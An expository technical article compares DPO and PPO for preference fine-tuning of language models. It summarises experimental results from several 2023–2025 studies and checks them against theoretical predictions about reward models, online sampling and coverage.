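PPO, the usual second-stage optimizer, raises the probability of sampled responses that scored better than expected and lowers the probability of the rest. Another network, the value model, estimates the expected score. PPO can reuse a response for several updates, but stops using it once the policy has moved too far from the version that generated it. All this is expensive, and Raheja and Pochhi advise using PPO only with a budget for four to eight times the training cost.

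### What developers use now

Many open models still learn preferences with DPO or a similar method and learn other skills by reinforcement learning. Tülu 3, a fully open recipe from November 2024, uses about a million instruction examples, then about a million preference pairs, and finally reinforcement learning on roughly 10,000 prompts whose answers a program can check. Lambert reports in the September 2026 edition of his book that Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, both from 2025, came with synthetic preference data for DPO-style training.

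Models built for reasoning rely more on reinforcement learning. In DeepSeek R1's training, most of the reward comes from checkable answers, and reward models for general preferences are used only in the last stage. For some 2026 models, such as Nemotron 3 Ultra, developers train separate specialist models, largely by reinforcement learning, and then distil them into one.

Reinforcement learning's growing share comes from training in which a program that checks answers replaces the learned reward, so it isn't evidence about how best to use preference labels. On preference data, Lambert judges DPO and similar methods "a hair behind" reinforcement learning. He still advises most practitioners to start with them because they are simple and the data usually matter more than the algorithm. He expects investment in reasoning models to bring reinforcement learning back into preference training.

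### DPO was ahead in 2023

DPO outperformed PPO in every direct comparison that Rafailov and colleagues reported when they introduced it. In the most controlled test, GPT-2-large continued film reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. They trained each method with several settings and plotted reward against KL divergence from the reference policy. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of divergence. Such a plot is closer to the theory than a win rate, because a method that earns more reward at every divergence also has the higher regularized value at every $\beta$.

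DPO even beat a version of PPO that used the true reward. Sampling error can't explain this. With the true reward, an exact second stage would find the best regularized policy the network can represent, so these PPO runs must have fallen short of their optimum.

The other tests had no known reward. On Reddit summaries, with the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to the human-written summary 61 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for PPO. Human raters chose DPO over PPO in 58 percent of 272 responses, with a 95 percent interval of about 52 to 64 percent. On news articles, which neither method had trained on, the win rates were 36 percent for DPO and 26 percent for PPO.

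Rafailov et al. (2023) had no working PPO baseline for the HH-RLHF dialogues, because the publicly available PPO model they tried did not beat the untuned Pythia-2.8B with any prompt or sampling temperature they tested. They used the best of 128 sampled responses as a stand-in for PPO, and DPO did about as well.

### PPO moved ahead in 2024

PPO is easy to run badly. Xu, Fu and colleagues measured how much this affects performance on APPS, a set of programming problems, using a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model (*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, 2024).

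| Training | Introductory problems solved within five attempts |
|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 38.6% |
| Basic PPO, batches of 64 | 18.0% |
| PPO with normalized advantages | 38.1% |
| The same, with large batches | 42.3% |
| The same, with a slowly moving reference policy | 44.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% |

An advantage is the amount by which a response's score exceeds the expected score. Basic PPO trails DPO by 16 points, whereas tuned PPO leads it by 10. The moving reference also changes the problem, since in the theorems the KL penalty is measured from a fixed policy.

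Tuning PPO mattered much less on dialogue. With Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, a separate reward model not used in training gave basic PPO an average score of 0.706, tuned PPO 0.718 and DPO 0.611. GPT-4 preferred PPO to DPO in 42 percent of comparisons, DPO in 30 percent, and called the rest ties. Excluding ties, PPO won 58 percent, the same share by which human raters had favoured DPO's summaries a year earlier.

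Xu and colleagues also trained an iterative version of DPO on the model's own responses, labeled by a learned reward model. It scored 0.678, so fresh responses and an explicit reward closed about 60 percent of the gap without PPO. The remaining gap could come from the optimizer, the strength of the penalty, or how often each method drew new samples.

The programming results are weaker evidence about RLHF because they involved no learned reward model. PPO received a reward of 10 for code that passed every test and 0 otherwise. On CodeContests, a harder set of problems, PPO solved 22.4 percent, supervised training 15.2 percent and DPO none. DPO can therefore fail badly on code, but the experiment didn't compare two ways of learning from the same preference labels.

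### The same labels for both methods

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) has the broadest comparison of the two methods with equal data. It starts from Tülu 2 13B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, and uses the same labelled comparisons for DPO and for PPO's reward model. Each dataset had 60,908 comparisons, except Chatbot Arena, which had 20,465. Each score below is the mean over six categories of benchmarks, from factual knowledge to safety.

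| Preference data | DPO | PPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | +1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | +0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.2 |

PPO outscored DPO on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average, and the difference was statistically significant. The choice of data mattered far more, with DPO's average score ranging from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets.

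Later papers don't always summarize these results accurately. Raheja and Pochhi write that DPO can match PPO on high-quality data, but PPO's lead on UltraFeedback, the best dataset here, is as large as on any other. Pan and colleagues cite the study, among others, as evidence that DPO is more sensitive to data quality than PPO, but in the table the best and worst datasets differ by 6.3 points for both methods.

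On the Chatbot Arena data, PPO's whole lead in the overall average comes from safety, where it scored 79.4 and DPO scored 67.3. DPO averages 0.9 points higher across the other five categories. Both methods scored below the starting model's 91.8 on safety, and Ivison and colleagues suspect that Chatbot Arena's volunteers tend to prefer more toxic answers. If so, DPO may have scored lower on safety because it followed the labels more closely.

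### Stronger reward models and new prompts

In theory, a larger reward model can help or hurt, because it reduces misspecification but adds estimation error. Ivison and colleagues varied the reward model's size and training data, then used each version to train the same 13-billion-parameter policy on UltraFeedback prompts. The "Mix" training data adds several other preference datasets to UltraFeedback.

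| Reward model | RewardBench score | Gain from choosing the best of 16 responses | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | +5.8 | 62.2 |
| 13B, Mix | 79.8 | +7.3 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | +10.3 | 62.8 |
| 70B, Mix | 73.9 | +9.5 | 61.8 |

Increasing the reward model from 13 to 70 billion parameters on the same data nearly doubled the gain from choosing the best of 16 responses, but added only 0.6 points after PPO. Most of those 0.6 points came from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, where accuracy rose from 53 to 58 percent. A theorem that bounds the policy's error by the reward model's error doesn't explain why selection improved so much more than the trained policy. PPO may not have optimized the new reward well, or the reward model may have improved on distinctions that the benchmarks don't measure.

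The larger reward model also worked well with a smaller KL penalty $\beta$. The theory predicts that a more accurate reward allows a smaller $\beta$, because lowering $\beta$ magnifies errors in the reward.

PPO beat DPO with all four reward models, even the one that scored only 61 on RewardBench. This doesn't refute the prediction that DPO does better when the reward class is too small, because a reward model's low score can come from its training data, and even the smallest reward model had as many parameters as the policy.

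New prompts helped only when they matched the test. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 46 percent before preference training to 62 percent with prompts from its training set and a 70-billion-parameter reward model. Adding mathematics and programming prompts to the general mix slightly lowered the overall average for every reward model. The weakest reward model, which was trained on UltraFeedback, did worse on mathematics with prompts from any other source. These results fit the earlier argument that unlabelled prompts can correct the mix of tasks but are useful only where the reward model is accurate.

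On a newer base model, Llama 3 8B, DPO averaged 64.1, PPO with an 8-billion-parameter reward model 64.9, and PPO with a 70-billion-parameter one 65.8. (The paper's text says that DPO did better here, which contradicts its own table.)

### Do fresh responses explain the gap?

PPO uses both a reward model and fresh responses sampled during training. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared online and offline training without PPO, using the IPO loss for both. The offline method trained on a fixed set of labelled pairs. The two-stage online method first fitted a preference model to that same set, then trained on pairs sampled from the current policy and labelled by the preference model.

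The policies and the learned preference models had 770 million parameters, and an 11-billion-parameter preference model was used in place of human judgement. Across four datasets, the online method generally had a higher win rate at the same KL divergence and a higher peak win rate. The paper shows the gaps only in plots. They are larger for summarization and helpfulness than for harmlessness and Chatbot Arena.

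This reverses the ranking that Rafailov and colleagues found on a similar plot. The two comparisons used different tasks, models and optimizers. The two-stage method did better when both methods used the same loss, so DPO's lead in the earlier plot may have come from poor PPO training.

**Coverage alone doesn't explain the online advantage.** Tang and colleagues trained the offline method on every pair the online run had produced, in shuffled order. Although the responses and labels were the same, the offline method improved little except on Chatbot Arena. With a correct policy class, enough data and exact optimization, the order wouldn't matter. But when the policy class is too small, the mix of pairs near the end of training affects which policy an online method converges to.

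Results with larger policies support this explanation. As the policy grew from 770 million to 11 billion parameters, shuffled online data closed much more of the gap on two of the three tasks. The gap to the ordinary offline method also narrowed, but more slowly.

The same experiment tests what happens when a policy becomes larger than its reward model, because the preference model stayed at 770 million parameters. If parameter counts measured statistical difficulty, the offline method should have fallen further behind as its policy grew. If the preference model had become the limiting factor, the offline method should eventually have overtaken the online one. The gap narrowed, which fits the misspecification theory better, but the offline method never overtook the online one.

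**The online policies were probably far from their theoretical optimum.** If the second stage were solved exactly, the policy's implicit reward would rank responses in the same order as the fitted reward. The learned preference models ranked 70 to 90 percent of training pairs correctly, but the online policies' implicit rewards ranked slightly fewer than half correctly. The offline policies' implicit rewards ranked 60 to 70 percent correctly, yet those policies wrote worse responses than the online ones. Accuracy on the training pairs is therefore a poor proxy for either gap in the theorems.

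Tang and colleagues also report a result that they believe existing theory can't predict. They trained an offline policy on pairs in which a well-trained online policy had generated both responses. They expected the offline policy to improve on the online one, but it was only slightly better than the starting model. However, the closed form improves on the reference policy, which was still the starting model. Comparing two excellent responses may also reveal little about what separates excellent responses from ordinary ones. Training worked better when the starting model generated at least one response in each pair.

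Whether fresh samples help also depends on how often the reference policy produces good responses. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which PPO was trained on samples of varying age against a learned reward. Fresher samples gave faster progress and better results when the reward favoured very short responses, which the reference policy rarely wrote, but made little difference when it favoured responses of average length. The age of the samples wouldn't matter if the second stage were solved exactly, so these experiments measure how easily training reaches an optimum far from the reference policy.

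Training can also fall between online and offline. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes "semi-online" DPO, which updates the model that generates the responses to match the model in training every $s$ steps. At $s=1$ the method is fully online, and a larger $s$ makes it more like ordinary DPO. Varying $s$ isolates the effect of fresh samples better than comparing PPO with DPO, which also changes the loss.

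### Does a mismatch with the data hurt DPO more?

Xu and colleagues tested this on the SafeRLHF dataset, aiming to put safety ahead of helpfulness. They first trained Llama 2 7B on general instructions, so its usual responses differed from those in the preference data. Then they repeated the experiment after further supervised training on the dataset's safe responses.

| Method | Safe responses, original start | Safe responses, closer start | Change in helpfulness score |
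|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 55.4% | 71.8% | +2.6 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 99.6% | +2.8 |

The mismatch clearly hurt DPO's safety more than PPO's, but PPO's safety was already near 100 percent. On helpfulness, where both methods had room to improve, they gained about equally.

DPO became safer when Xu and colleagues removed pairs with two unsafe responses from the preference data. Also removing pairs with two safe responses made it safer still, but lowered its helpfulness score from 2.46 to −2.86. Only those pairs were labelled by helpfulness, so the remaining data contained little information about what makes an answer helpful. In the linear theory, this is a loss of coverage in one feature direction, which would harm a reward model too. The experiment didn't include PPO on the filtered data, so we can't tell which method the filtering would harm more.

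### Predictions against the record

The verdicts below concern the language-model studies in this section. Smaller controlled experiments sometimes point the other way.

| Prediction | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer comparisons favour RLHF | None of these studies varied the number of comparisons for both methods while holding the data source fixed | Untested here |
| A weak reward model favours DPO | PPO won with all four reward models in Ivison and colleagues; the online method stayed ahead of offline IPO when its policy outgrew the preference model | Contradicted so far, but no study established that only the reward class was too small |
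| Poor coverage hurts DPO more | A mismatched start hurt DPO's safety more, but the same pairs in shuffled order rarely closed the gap with online training | Partly supported |
| Equal classes give no gap | PPO led by 0.7 points when the reward model and policy started from the same network | Untested, because the same network doesn't give the same class |

The controlled experiments by Shi and colleagues and by Swamy and colleagues give conflicting results on how the number of comparisons affects the gap between PPO and DPO. Ivison and colleagues found that PPO led by 1.2 points with both 20,465 comparisons from Chatbot Arena and 60,908 from UltraFeedback, but this can't resolve the conflict because the two datasets differ in much more than size.

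### Why the match is loose

The theorem on equal classes doesn't cover a reward model and a policy built from the same network, because only the policy works token by token and because training changes the features that the log-linear theory holds fixed. The theorem is therefore compatible with a gap of 0.7 benchmark points, but it would also be compatible with a gap of 5 points or a gap in DPO's favour. The theory doesn't quantify how much the two classes differ for a particular network.

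Preference labels often don't come from people choosing at random according to the Bradley–Terry model. The preference data for Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 use responses from Qwen 3 32B as winners and responses from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B as losers, so the label depends only on which model wrote the response. By Pan and colleagues' formula for separately drawn winners and losers, DPO's unrestricted target multiplies the reference probability by a power of the ratio of the large model's probability to the small model's. The exponent is $1/\beta$, which is 10 at $\beta=0.1$. A model may learn useful behaviour from such data, but an error bound for estimating human rewards doesn't describe what it learns.

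Preference labels for code may also be separable, because a correct program always beats an incorrect one. The DPO loss would then have no finite optimum, which could have contributed to DPO's collapse on CodeContests, where the model wrote meaningless code after one pass through the data. PPO avoided this problem because its reward came from test results instead of a learned reward model.

*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) attributes DPO's overfitting on noisy data to the lack of a separate reward model, which would smooth out the noise. But a reward model with the same features as DPO and no penalty fits exactly the same noise, so adding one isn't enough. A simpler reward class, a penalty or early stopping could smooth out the noise.

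Comparisons that give PPO and DPO the same number of labels can still be unequal in other ways. PPO uses more computation and has more settings to tune, and its final distance from the reference policy depends on when training stops. Ivison and colleagues found that tuning PPO's KL penalty was important, while Rafailov and colleagues barely tuned DPO's $\beta$ for summarization. Some of the measured gaps may therefore reflect the choice of penalty.

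Win rates and benchmark averages measure neither the regularized nor the unregularized gap. A win counts the same whether the judge prefers the response slightly or strongly. To convert wins into the theorems' units, researchers need the true reward, the divergence from the reference policy and the best value any policy could achieve. They know the reward when a sentiment classifier defines it, and they can simulate a judge with a large preference model. For people's actual preferences, they have only further noisy comparisons.
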